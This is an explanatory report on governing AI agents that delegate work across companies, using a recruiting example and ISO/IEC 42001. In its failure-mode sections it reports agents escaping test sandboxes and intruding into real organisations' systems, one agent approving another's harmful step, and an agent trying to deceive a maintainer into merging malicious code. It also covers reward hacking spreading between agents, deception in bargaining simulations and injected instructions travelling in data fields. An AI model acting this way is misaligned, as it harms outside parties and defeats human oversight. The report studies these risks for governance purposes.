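# Governing AI agents that delegate across organisational boundaries, and what AI management standards leave open

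## What does it mean for an AI agent to delegate to another organisation's agent?

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model, the type of model behind chatbots, to pursue a goal. It plans a step, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment system, observes the result, and repeats. Companies run agents that write code, process documents, answer customers and bargain with suppliers. A few are starting to connect their agents to other companies' agents, so that one company's agent can hand a task to another's, along with the necessary data and sometimes payment.

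The best-known standards and laws for managing AI address one organisation, or one defined role, at a time. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for an organisation's own AI policies, roles and audits. Colorado's AI Act gives companies duties according to their role. When an agent passes work to another firm's agent, it creates a relationship between the two organisations, and it is much less clear which rules, if any, cover that relationship.

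### Agents, principals and hand-offs

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote the framework *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. They treat the loop as the defining feature of an agent; a system without one is a workflow or a prompt. They explain that a control program around the model, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. The harness can also contain checkpoints where the agent waits for a person's approval, so whoever runs the agent partly decides how much it does unsupervised.

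The deploying organisation is the one that runs an agent and is accountable for it. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. Often these are the same party. But when an accounting firm runs an agent that files a client's tax return, the firm is the deploying organisation and the client is the principal.

*When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an encounter between agents with different principals. A person asks an assistant to find a reliable sedan for under $35,000, and the assistant contacts the sales agents of three dealerships. To the buyer, each sales agent is a counterparty agent, meaning an agent that another organisation runs and that one's own agent deals with. The assistant is bargaining with the dealers, not delegating to them. It would be delegating if it engaged an inspection firm's agent to have the car checked, and let that agent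 book a mechanic and spend up to $150.

Delegation means passing on a task, the authority to carry it out, and some responsibility for the outcome. If the inspection firm's agent passed the job on to a garage's agent, that would be sub-delegation, meaning delegation by an agent that was itself acting under delegated authority. A hand-off is any point at which a task, data or authority passes from one agent to another. A delegation chain is the sequence of hand-offs from the first principal to the agent that finally acts.

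### What moves at a hand-off

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), defines intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. It sets roles and boundaries, makes the intent clear, and includes some way for the parties to establish trust. The paper distinguishes this from only splitting a job into parts. A spreadsheet that spreads a calculation over eight processor cores divides the work, but no core gains permission to do anything new and nobody would hold one to account.

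Authority, responsibility and accountability are easy to confuse. In everyday terms, authority is permission to do something, such as read a file, spend money or commit the principal to a contract. Responsibility is the duty to do the task. Accountability is having to answer for the outcome, including to people who never dealt with the delegate. A manager who tells an assistant to buy laptops delegates some authority and some responsibility, but still has to answer to the finance director if the wrong laptops arrive.

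Accountability is awkward to apply to software. An agent can hold permissions and carry out duties, but, as Reid and colleagues point out, threats of dismissal or a lawsuit have no effect on it. They conclude that every agent should have an identifiable responsible party who answers for its actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on it. So when one firm's agent delegates a task to another's, authority can pass between the two programs in a fraction of a second, but accountability has to rest with people or companies who may not have discussed it.

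How much it makes sense to hand over depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics, of which three seem to matter most for work that leaves the organisation:

- Verifiability: how cheaply the delegator can check the result. Software can check a mathematical proof, whereas open-ended research calls for a trusted delegate or expensive review.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the effects. Deleting a draft email is easy; taking back a sent email or an executed trade is another matter.
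- Contextuality: how much background the delegate needs, some of it sensitive. The more it needs, the more private information the delegator exposes.

A task is well suited to delegation to another organisation's agent if it is easy to check, easy to undo and requires little background information. The delegator must also decide how closely to prescribe the steps and whether to monitor the work continuously, at intervals or only when a specific event prompts a check.

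According to Tomašev and colleagues, an agent with a task can do the work itself, delegate it to a sub-agent whose capabilities are fully known, delegate it to an agent with which it has already established trust, or try one it has never worked with. The capabilities of another firm's agent will seldom be fully known. That agent also has its own principal, which raises what economists call the principal-agent problem, where someone who acts for you may have different aims and may withhold information. Tomašev and colleagues think most present-day agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, but they expect this to change once agents act for many different people and organisations whose objectives the other side does not know. Longer delegation chains add to the difficulty. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, a slight misreading of what A wanted can pass down the chain unchallenged.

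### Three tiers of governance

Whether the delegator can do anything about such problems depends on what rules the two sides share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under **singular governance**, one organisation governs every agent in the system. It sets each agent's goals and permissions, and it controls the medium through which the agents interact, such as a network or a shared file system. It can read all the logs, test the system as a whole and withdraw a permission without anyone else's approval. An IT help-desk system that sorts tickets and resets passwords is a typical case. Buying the agent from a vendor does not change the tier, because Reid and colleagues treat the organisation and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent. The system can still be hard to govern, even though one organisation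 holds every available control.

In **federated governance**, several organisations deploy agents under rules that they all accept. The participants may write these rules together, or a mediating party such as a marketplace may set them as a condition of entry. The rules come with an agreement covering obligations, disputes and liability, and with shared infrastructure, which can include common message formats, an identity system and monitoring. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because a shared framework connects them.

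When its agent delegates to another organisation's agent, the deploying organisation can no longer oversee and control the whole system. It still governs its own agents, and can require a person's approval before a large purchase. But it cannot inspect how the counterparty has designed or configured its agent, or what that agent is doing at a given moment. Each organisation's logs and monitoring cover only its own side unless the shared framework connects them, and no participant can test the combined system alone. Once an agent has made a commitment to another firm or sent it data, the deploying organisation cannot reverse the step by itself. It needs the other firm's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court, all of which work at human speed.

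In **open environments**, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central governing body. The deploying organisation also loses the backing of agreed rules. It cannot oblige the other side to disclose anything, and it may not know which principal a counterparty agent acts for, or even whether the counterparty is an AI agent. No party has the authority to issue identities to everyone or to order a shutdown. Reid and colleagues advise treating any counterparty as possibly hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first. An organisation that still wants to operate there can limit its agent's tools and goals until little can go wrong. Or it can give the agent wide scope and join voluntary standards for identity and reputation, though Reid and colleagues describe the infrastructure for these as largely immature.

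Reid and colleagues write that an organisation moves between tiers by its own deployment decisions, which is in slight tension with a caution they give elsewhere. A company may build a service agent for human customers and classify it under singular governance. If a customer then sends their own agent to talk to it, an outside agent has joined the system without any decision by the company. The tiers also describe interactions better than they describe firms. The same purchasing agent could work with colleagues' agents under one company's rules in the morning and bargain on a marketplace in the afternoon.

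### How common is it?

The evidence so far suggests that delegation between different organisations' agents is not very common. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents for their account of the market in mid-2026. They thank ten people by name, so the account is a rough picture from informed observers, not a survey.

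Companies mostly used agents internally for work that staff or software could check, such as coding and research, or used tightly limited customer-facing agents to extract information from documents or answer queries from a handbook. Organisations had several agents but rarely connected them deliberately, apart from using coding tools that start parallel worker agents for parts of a job. Reid and colleagues had yet to see an organisation intentionally link agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. When a customer-facing system passed a query from one agent to a specialist agent, it usually passed the whole original context too, and often only one agent was active at a time.

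That finding covers only agents inside firms, but a company that has not connected its own agents to each other seems unlikely to be among the first to connect them to another company's. In the live cases between firms that Reid and colleagues describe, agents deal mostly with people. Walmart uses agents from the vendor Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, at scale and within set parameters, but humans negotiate for the suppliers. Agents from HappyRobot negotiate freight rates by phone and email for operators including DHL, Ryder and Flexport, and the carriers they negotiate with are still largely represented by people.

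In some markets, companies' software already deals with other companies' software without using language models. Tesla's Autobidder bids on behalf of a large battery in South Australia, and advertising exchanges settle automated auctions in milliseconds. Companies will evidently let a program commit money in dealings with other companies' programs when the market's rules are tight and the choices are narrow. Language-model agents are also gaining authority to spend money. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases. The merchant and the banks can recognise that an agent made the transaction, and the merchant does not need an agent of its own.

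A more complete example appeared in Moscow in late November 2026. Chugueva (2026), in *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that an agent representing the Russian fertiliser company PhosAgro had bought 100 tons of reagent from an agent of the Indian company Pharcos. The agents negotiated and executed the deal, worth over 30 million rupees (about $320,000), on GigaNetwork, a platform owned by Russia's largest bank, Sber. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (2026), in *ИИ-агенты из России и Индии провели трансграничную сделку на платформе "Сбера"*, reported that this was the first cross-border deal that agents from the two countries had carried out themselves.

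Sber presented the purchase as a demonstration at its own conference, so it is good evidence that such deals are possible but not that firms are making them. A regional news report, Псковское агентство информации's *Сбер научил ИИ-агентов договариваться и заключать сделки*, describes the bank's plans for a related platform, GigaCowork, on which a company's agent would collect and compare suppliers' offers, close a deal with another company's agent and track its execution. If all the trading firms accept Sber's terms, that would be federated governance with a bank as the mediating party. In the interview Ведомости's *Александр Ведяхин* (2026), even Sber's first deputy chairman said only that agents may soon become regular participants in deals, especially between companies.

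Vendors elsewhere are similarly restrained. Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement-agent start-up Lio, said in an October 2026 podcast that no customer starts with a fully autonomous negotiating agent, because at first they trust neither the company nor the technology. As 鲍 summarises the interview in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, Lio's agent initially proposes a move in each round and a person approves it. Customers then widen the agent's authority from purchases of a few thousand dollars to tens and even hundreds of thousands. For supply contracts worth hundreds of millions, human specialists stay involved throughout. Because Keil has a product to sell, his admission that customers initially lack trust is more believable than his account of how smoothly that trust grows. On 4 December 2026, Venkit and colleagues at Salesforce, which also sells agents, still set their car-buying scene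 in the near future.

Almost all of these cases are purchases or negotiations. None of them involves one firm's agent giving another firm's agent a job to do on its principal's behalf, with data, a budget and freedom to pass on part of the work. Illustrating delegation in that full sense therefore requires a hypothetical example.

### A recruiting example

An employer receives 200 applications for a job. Its recruiting agent, A, handles them, which includes checking the applicants' claims about their education and work. The employer has a contract with a screening firm, so A delegates these checks to that firm's agent, B. The request sets a budget of $2,000, or $10 per applicant, and a time limit of ten days. It also lists the data fields B may use: name, date of birth, degree, university, year of graduation and most recent employer.

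The screening firm confirms employment itself but buys degree checks from a credential-verification firm under a separate contract. B therefore passes that part of the job to C, the verification firm's agent. B leaves out the employer field, which C does not need, and gives C $800 of the budget and six of the ten days. C compares each claimed degree with university records and returns the results. B combines them with its own employment checks and sends A a single report on day nine. The employer's recruiters read the report before deciding whom to interview.

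The work passed from A to B and then from B to C, and the results came back the same way. The second hand-off is a sub-delegation, because B was spending the employer's money and using data that the employer had entrusted to it. The agents' principals are harder to identify than their deployers. A acts for the employer. B belongs to the screening firm, which answers for it, but the checks are for the employer's benefit and depend on the employer's permission. C takes its instructions from B, and C's own firm has no contract with the employer. The 200 applicants are not principals of any of the agents, even though their personal details are moving between the three companies.

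Reid and colleagues describe federated governance as a common framework that spans all the participating organisations. Each link here looks like a small federated arrangement with a contract behind it, but neither contract spans all three organisations. The employer governs A, the screening firm governs B, and the credential-verification firm governs C, which leaves open who governs the chain from A to B to C as a whole.

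## What goes wrong when agents work across organisational boundaries?

In the recruiting example, each firm can inspect its own agent, but nobody can inspect all three. Firms would still catch many mistakes by noticing that their own agent had misbehaved. Failures are harder to catch when each agent seems to its own firm to be working correctly and the damage comes from how the agents interact.

The evidence for such failures is uneven. Reid and colleagues give a broad catalogue, but most of it consists of predictions based on how agents work and how little each organisation can see. They note that real-world data on agent failures is scarce. Public databases capture harms only once they are public, and firms have reputational reasons not to disclose the subtler failures they find themselves. Researchers have produced some of the failures in laboratory simulations. The best-documented cases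 of observed harm date from 2026, when AI developers and a government institute were testing agents that went on to act on other organisations' real systems.

### Words that change meaning at the boundary

Suppose B asks C to return "verified" or "not verified" for each applicant's degree. C's firm marks a degree as verified if the university has a graduate with that name, degree and year. B's firm assumes the university has also matched the date of birth. An applicant who shares a name with a real graduate therefore passes, and the employer interviews somebody who never took the degree.

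Reid and colleagues call the underlying problem semantic divergence, where two sides use the same words, field names or units but mean different things by them. Neither agent reports an error, because each acts consistently on its own reading. A fixed message format offers limited help, because software can reject a reply with an empty field but can't detect that the two sides mean different things by "verified". The time limit can be misread in the same way. If B means six calendar days and C's firm counts working days, C can deliver late while its own records show that it was on time.

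Inside one organisation, agents can reduce the risk by handing over the whole original context, as some customer-facing systems do. Firms have good reasons not to do this with each other. B did not tell C who the applicants' employers were because C did not need to know, and a firm may also want to keep its clients, prices or internal rules to itself. But the less background the receiving agent gets, the more it has to guess. A dishonest counterparty could exploit the ambiguity, a risk that Reid and colleagues take from the security organisation OWASP. These are all predictions about agents, but fairly safe ones, since people in different firms often misread each other's forms.

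### Records that cannot be joined

Suppose an honest applicant graduated under a different surname. C finds no record of her, B reports her degree as not verified, and a recruiter drops her. When she complains, the employer has to establish which agents and principals caused the outcome, a task known as attribution. Its own records contain only A's request and the report that came back on day nine. The screening firm and the credential-verification firm hold the rest, and the employer has no contract with the credential-verification firm.

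All three sets of records together might not show who was at fault. If each firm gives the job its own reference number, somebody has to work out which entries belong together. Without a shared identity system, an entry may name an agent but not the company responsible for it. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. Even a complete record may not identify a single culprit, because the employer's list of data fields left out former names, B did not ask for them, and C treated a missing record as an answer.

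Attribution between organisations failed in July 2026, after an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company could tell that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, but not whose system it was. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

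OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's side of the timeline. OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills when the agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. In late May, an internal team had already seen an agent using an unauthorised message board, along with some disallowed internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not recognise the significance of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had gone public, so until then the evidence of the damage and the evidence of its cause were in different companies.

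The employer in the recruiting example would be better placed than Hugging Face, because it knows the screening firm and can start asking there. But OpenAI ran all the agents itself and still took weeks to understand what they were doing. In the recruiting example, three firms would have to do the same investigation together, and none of them has the complete records.

### Data that arrives without its conditions

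The applicants gave their details to the employer so that it could consider them for one job. A's request lists the fields B may use, but not what the applicants agreed to, how long anyone may keep the data, or whether anyone may use it again. If B then sends C 200 names and dates of birth with no conditions attached, nothing stops C from adding them to a commercial database of graduates. The contract between the two firms may forbid this, but the employer is not a party to that contract and cannot see what C does.

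Reid and colleagues call this a data obligation failure, meaning that data crosses to another organisation without the permissions and duties that belong to it. Agents can also reveal more than the data they need to send. B works for many employers, and if it mentioned to C that one check was urgent because a named competitor wanted the same applicant, it would disclose both the competitor's plans and the applicant's. One risk factor Reid and colleagues list is that agents trained to serve a single user may fail to recognise what is private to their organisation.

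To get the data deleted, the employer would have to ask the screening firm to ask the verification firm. Money can be just as hard to recover, for instance when an agent relies on an outdated spending limit and commits its firm to a purchase. This too is a prediction about agents, but organisations that pass personal data to subcontractors have long had this problem, and agents would mainly make it happen faster.

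### Patterns that appear only across many firms

Suppose C's firm serves dozens of screening firms, and one university changes how it lists joint degrees. C starts to report those degrees as not verified. Each employer sees one or two failed checks, which is normal. Only somebody with results from all the employers would notice that the failures were concentrated among graduates of one university. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap. Shared technology can widen the gap, because firms are likely to build their agents on the same few commercial models and the agents may then make the same mistakes at the same time. A firm cannot find out which model a counterparty uses unless an agreement requires disclosure.

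Other patterns arise because agents respond to one another. The strongest real-world evidence that Reid and colleagues cite for this involves older pricing software, not language models. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted algorithmic pricing. The programs had no explicit channel for communicating. A station's operator could see only that the station was earning more, while drivers paid the higher prices. In simulations, language-model agents have also converged on prices above the competitive level, and they can do so without being told to collude. In the recruiting example, B pays C $4 per applicant. If all the verification firms let agents set their prices, B could find every quote rising with no meeting or message to explain it.

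Agents can also overuse a resource they share. In GovSim, a simulation by Piatti and colleagues, groups of language-model agents drew on a renewable resource such as a fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, the agents depleted it quickly in most rounds, even though a sustainable strategy was available. A university's records office could be overused in the same way. Each verification agent gains by resubmitting its queries until it gets an answer, but the repeated queries slow the service for everyone, including agents that don't resubmit.

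Agents that bargain with each other can also deceive each other. Reid and colleagues report that agents have bargained in bad faith in simulated trading, and they describe an agent that falsely claims to have finished a job. C could tell B that it had consulted all the universities when it had looked up half of the degrees in an old database, and B could find out only by repeating the work. Language models also seem to be poor at spotting a bad actor among apparently cooperative ones. In WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, though the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In an experiment on group debate, adding one persuasive adversarial agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

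Outright attacks can spread as well. Somebody can plant text that instructs any AI agent reading it to take some action and pass the text on. An applicant could put such an instruction in the degree name field, and it would travel from A to B to C with the legitimate data. Reid and colleagues expect each organisation along the way to see only a small local oddity. Such attempts are already common on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, where a risk assessment counted 506 in 72 hours. That figure is a poor guide to how often agents obey, because it counts attempts and one actor was behind 60 duplicate posts.

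In the bargaining and resource simulations, researchers gave the agents competing aims but controlled both sides. A real screening firm would have its own lawyers, customers and reputation, any of which might make its agent behave better or worse than the simulated ones.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines in detail how agents influence one another. Reward hacking is cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The study covers 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing their design and analysis before running them.

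Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. Under the instructions, agents could not tailor code to the tests and had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault. It cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer.

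When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared record showing the code teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But 33% of the agents in teams had already cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to an extra sentence in the teams' instructions stating that any code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it.

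The finding about that sentence is directly relevant to delegation between firms. B needs a quick way to decide whether C's work is good enough to pay for, and the obvious check is whether all 200 applicants have a result in the right format. If C's firm tells its agents that B accepts any complete file, it has told them roughly what Vaid told the teams.

Catching a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated, nearly all of them after seeing it labelled as rejected. In another experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 68% when the record noted that an audit had overturned the decision.

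To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were honest. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating did not carry over in this setting.

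The headline rates come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna. The effect varied in strength across other OpenAI models. With gpt-4.1, 9% of agents cheated before an accepted cheat appeared in the record and 86% did so afterwards. With gpt-5.6-terra, the share rose less steeply, from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. These results don't reliably rank vendors, because Hu and colleagues, in a different set-up, found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI one. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

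All the agents worked for one operator, which is the most important limit on applying these findings to a chain that crosses organisations. Vaid wrote their instructions, ran the shared record and decided what counted as accepted. Most of the evidence on agents influencing one another comes from similar arrangements, with no separate companies, contracts or trade secrets. It shows that agents can pick up bad practice from each other, but not how often they would do so between firms.

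The rate between firms could well be lower, since C would seldom see how other companies' agents work. One of Vaid's comparisons suggests this. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem in the same conversation cheated in 70% of cases, against 32% for agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively. A hand-off between firms is probably closer to the written notes. But if a cheat did spread between firms, nobody could delete it from every firm's records or warn every agent.

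### Half of the system is closed to testing

The employer can test A on invented applicants, but it cannot test B and C this way or stop the screening firm from switching B to a new model next week. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap. They suggest that an organisation can build stand-ins for its counterparties, perhaps from copies of its own agent, but warn that the results then depend on its assumptions about the other side. In the recruiting example, the employer's stand-in for C would use "verified" in the employer's sense, so the misunderstanding would never come up in the test.

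Testing each agent separately and pooling the certificates would not show how the agents behave together. Vaid found that the same model, given the same rule against cheating, almost always followed the rule when alone and almost always broke it after seeing a cheat accepted. The three firms could test the whole chain together if they all agreed, but this is expensive. Each added agent multiplies the number of possible situations, and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so the firms would need many repeated runs.

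Even a developer with full control over its agents can miss severe misalignment. Anthropic can test its Claude models as much as it likes before release, but in September 2026 it acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as the behaviour it later found in its own cybersecurity tests.

### Outsiders who never agreed to take part

The Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, the model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from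 January 2026, among test runs that its first search had missed.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using. This is the closest parallel in the 2026 incidents to the two meanings of "verified", because two organisations that worked together had different beliefs about a shared system, neither checked, and third parties bore the consequences. The misunderstanding was between people, but it does not entirely excuse the models. In July Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment. By September it had concluded that the models had also discounted considerable evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly.

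The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately allowed internet access in 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the project's human maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it adds that agents came close to succeeding in several cases.

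These incidents provide limited evidence about how agents deal with each other. Each of Anthropic's runs involved one agent working alone. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The most extensive interaction was in OpenAI's case, where agents with separate tasks pooled their discoveries, divided up the work and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI recounts that one agent paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. No principal had authorised either agent to approve such a step. However, OpenAI ran all of the agents in its case and AISI ran all of its own, so none of these incidents involved one firm's agent formally delegating work to another firm's agent.

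The incidents do show the position of an organisation on the receiving end. Hugging Face had no agreement with OpenAI about these tests, and the companies that Claude entered had none with Anthropic. They had no shared log and no agreed way to stop the agents, and most depended on the deployer to tell them what had happened. GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, was a little better off because it had terms of service. It confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated them, and it worked with AISI to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. The 200 applicants in the recruiting example have less recourse, because they dealt only with the employer and may not know that B and C exist.

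## What does ISO/IEC 42001 govern, and where does it stop?

Each of the three firms in the recruiting example could hold a certificate for how it manages AI, probably for conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). ISO and IEC are international bodies that develop voluntary standards through their national members. Their joint subcommittee on AI, JTC 1/SC 42, prepared this one. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the ISO text without deviations.

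### What a certificate attests

In ISO's sense, a management system is the set of policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation runs some part of its work. A management system standard sets requirements for these, as ISO 9001 does for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same clause structure, so a firm that already follows either of those standards can build on what it has.

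The requirements in clauses 4 to 10 form a cycle. A firm defines what the system covers, assesses the risks, chooses and carries out measures to address them, checks whether the measures work and corrects what does not. To become certified, the firm hires an outside auditing company, called a certification body, which looks for evidence that the firm meets the standard's requirements and follows its own policies.

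A certificate therefore shows that an organisation runs a conforming management system within a scope it has defined. Auditors assess how the organisation manages its agents, so the certificate does not guarantee that those agents behave well or will do so in future. The standard sets no maximum error rate for an AI system and lets each firm choose its own criteria. The screening firm can conform if it decides that B may be wrong about one applicant in fifty, records its reasons, monitors the rate and acts when it rises. A competitor that tolerates one error in a thousand can hold the same certificate. Firms must still consider results, because clause 9.1 requires them to evaluate the management system's performance, and the standard's definition of performance includes the results of using AI.

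Under clause 4.3, the firm itself decides the scope of its management system and must document it. If the scope includes only one department, "organization" throughout the standard means only that department. The screening firm could get certification for only the team that runs its website chatbot and leave B out. An employer that asked only whether the firm was certified would correctly be told that it was, but wouldn't learn whether the certificate covered B.

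### What a certified firm has to do

Suppose the screening firm does include B. Clause 4.1 requires the firm to determine its role for each AI system. The standard's examples include provider, developer, deployer, customer and partner, and a firm can have several roles. The screening firm is the provider of a service built on B and a customer for a service built on C.

Clause 4.2 covers interested parties, meaning anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or believe it affects them. The 200 applicants qualify. The firm determines which parties are relevant, what they require, and which of those requirements its management system will address. It could record that applicants want to know who is checking their degrees and still decide not to address this.

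Under clause 5.3, the firm's top management assigns responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles and communicates them within the organisation. According to a note in the definitions, top management can also delegate authority within the organisation. This is the ordinary kind of delegation, from a board to its managers. The requirements do not mention one firm's agent passing authority to another firm's agent.

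The firm must also assess risks, including their consequences for itself, individuals and societies (clause 6.1.2). It must separately assess how an AI system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people (clause 6.1.4). The employer might find that somebody can lose an interview because of a false "not verified". It must document this finding but can choose whether to share it.

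Firms must repeat both assessments at planned intervals and when they propose significant changes (clauses 8.2 and 8.4). They must also repeat the risk assessment when a significant change occurs. If the verification firm replaces the model behind C, that could be a significant change for all three firms, but the employer can reassess the risk only if somebody tells it about the replacement.

The requirement most relevant to a delegation chain is in the last sentence of clause 8.1, which requires a firm to ensure that externally provided processes, products or services relevant to its AI management system are "controlled". A certified firm cannot opt out of this. For the employer, it covers B's checks and arguably C's, since C performs part of the service that the employer buys. But the clause does not specify how to control them or how far down the chain the control must reach.

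Internal audits under clause 9.2 check whether the management system meets the standard and the firm's own requirements, and whether the firm is implementing it effectively. They give the firm no right to audit other firms. The employer can audit the screening firm if their contract allows it, but it has no contract with the verification firm.

### The controls that reach outside the firm

In the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, Annex A lists 38 controls, which are specific measures against risk, and Annex B gives guidance on carrying them out. Firms do not have to use them all. Under clause 6.1.3, a firm works out which controls it needs, checks them against Annex A for omissions, and writes a statement of applicability that records which controls it includes or excludes, and why. It may exclude a control because, for example, it judged the control unnecessary in its risk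 assessment. To know what a certificate covers, a customer therefore needs to read the statement of applicability along with the scope.

Under control A.6.2.8, the firm decides at which stages of an AI system's life to keep event logs, but it must keep them at least while the system is in use. According to the guidance, logs can include the date and time of each use, the data the system worked on, and any outputs outside the intended range. The firm keeps the logs for as long as the system's intended use requires, within its own retention policy and subject to any legal rules. The control does not include a common log format or a reference number shared by several firms.

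Control A.8.4 requires a firm to have a plan for communicating incidents to users of the AI system. The guidance adds that the firm should understand its obligations to notify other interested parties, which may come from laws or contracts. Control A.8.3 requires a way for interested parties to report harm to the firm.

The controls in A.10 address relationships with other firms directly:

- A.10.2 requires the organisation to ensure that it and its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties have divided up the responsibilities in the AI system's life cycle. The guidance has the firm document every party involved and its role.
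- A.10.3 requires a process to ensure that the firm's use of suppliers fits its own approach to responsible AI. If a supplier's system performs badly or affects people in ways that conflict with that approach, the guidance has the firm require corrective action.
- A.10.4 requires the firm to consider its customers' expectations and needs. The guidance recommends understanding which responsibilities lie with the provider and which with the customer, and telling customers the limits within which a system is valid.

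ISO/IEC 42001 also covers how a firm divides responsibilities with outside parties. A firm that adopts A.10.2 must make sure that responsibilities have been allocated between it and its supplier, and can't just assume that the supplier is responsible for something. The parties decide who is responsible for what. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes the standard as light on detail and says that it does not impose prescriptive requirements.

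### The case that the standard is enough

The standard's limited detail could be an advantage. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), its subcommittee SC 42 approved the project plan for ISO/IEC 42001 in October 2020, when few companies had any use for language-model agents. Detailed rules for the AI systems of that year would be of little help now. A duty to control outside services still applies when the service is an agent, and firms can add their own controls to the list in Annex A.

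The standard also defines an organisation broadly, as a company, a partnership, or a part or combination of such bodies, incorporated or not. Three firms could apparently form a joint body, draw one scope around A, B and C, and seek a single certificate for the chain, but they would need a joint top management with power over all three agents. Firms that trade in ten-dollar background checks seem unlikely to set that up, though a marketplace operator or a long-term consortium might.

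Contracts are a more realistic way to extend the standard along a chain. The employer can refuse to buy from a screening firm unless B is within the scope of the firm's certificate, and can require the firm to impose the same condition on its own suppliers. The employer can also demand incident notices within 24 hours or a list of all subcontractors. A certified screening firm would have to take these demands seriously, because the standard suggests considering contractual obligations under clause 4.1 and covers customers' needs under A.10.4. Large buyers could spread good practice this way without waiting for a new standard.

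Speeki's *ISO 42001 as the governance foundation for agentic AI*, a vendor's blog post, argues that clauses 4 to 6 already provide for the necessary accountability, and that a firm using them for agents should state explicitly how much decision-making authority it gives those agents. This is a reasonable use of the standard, but the firm has to add that statement itself.

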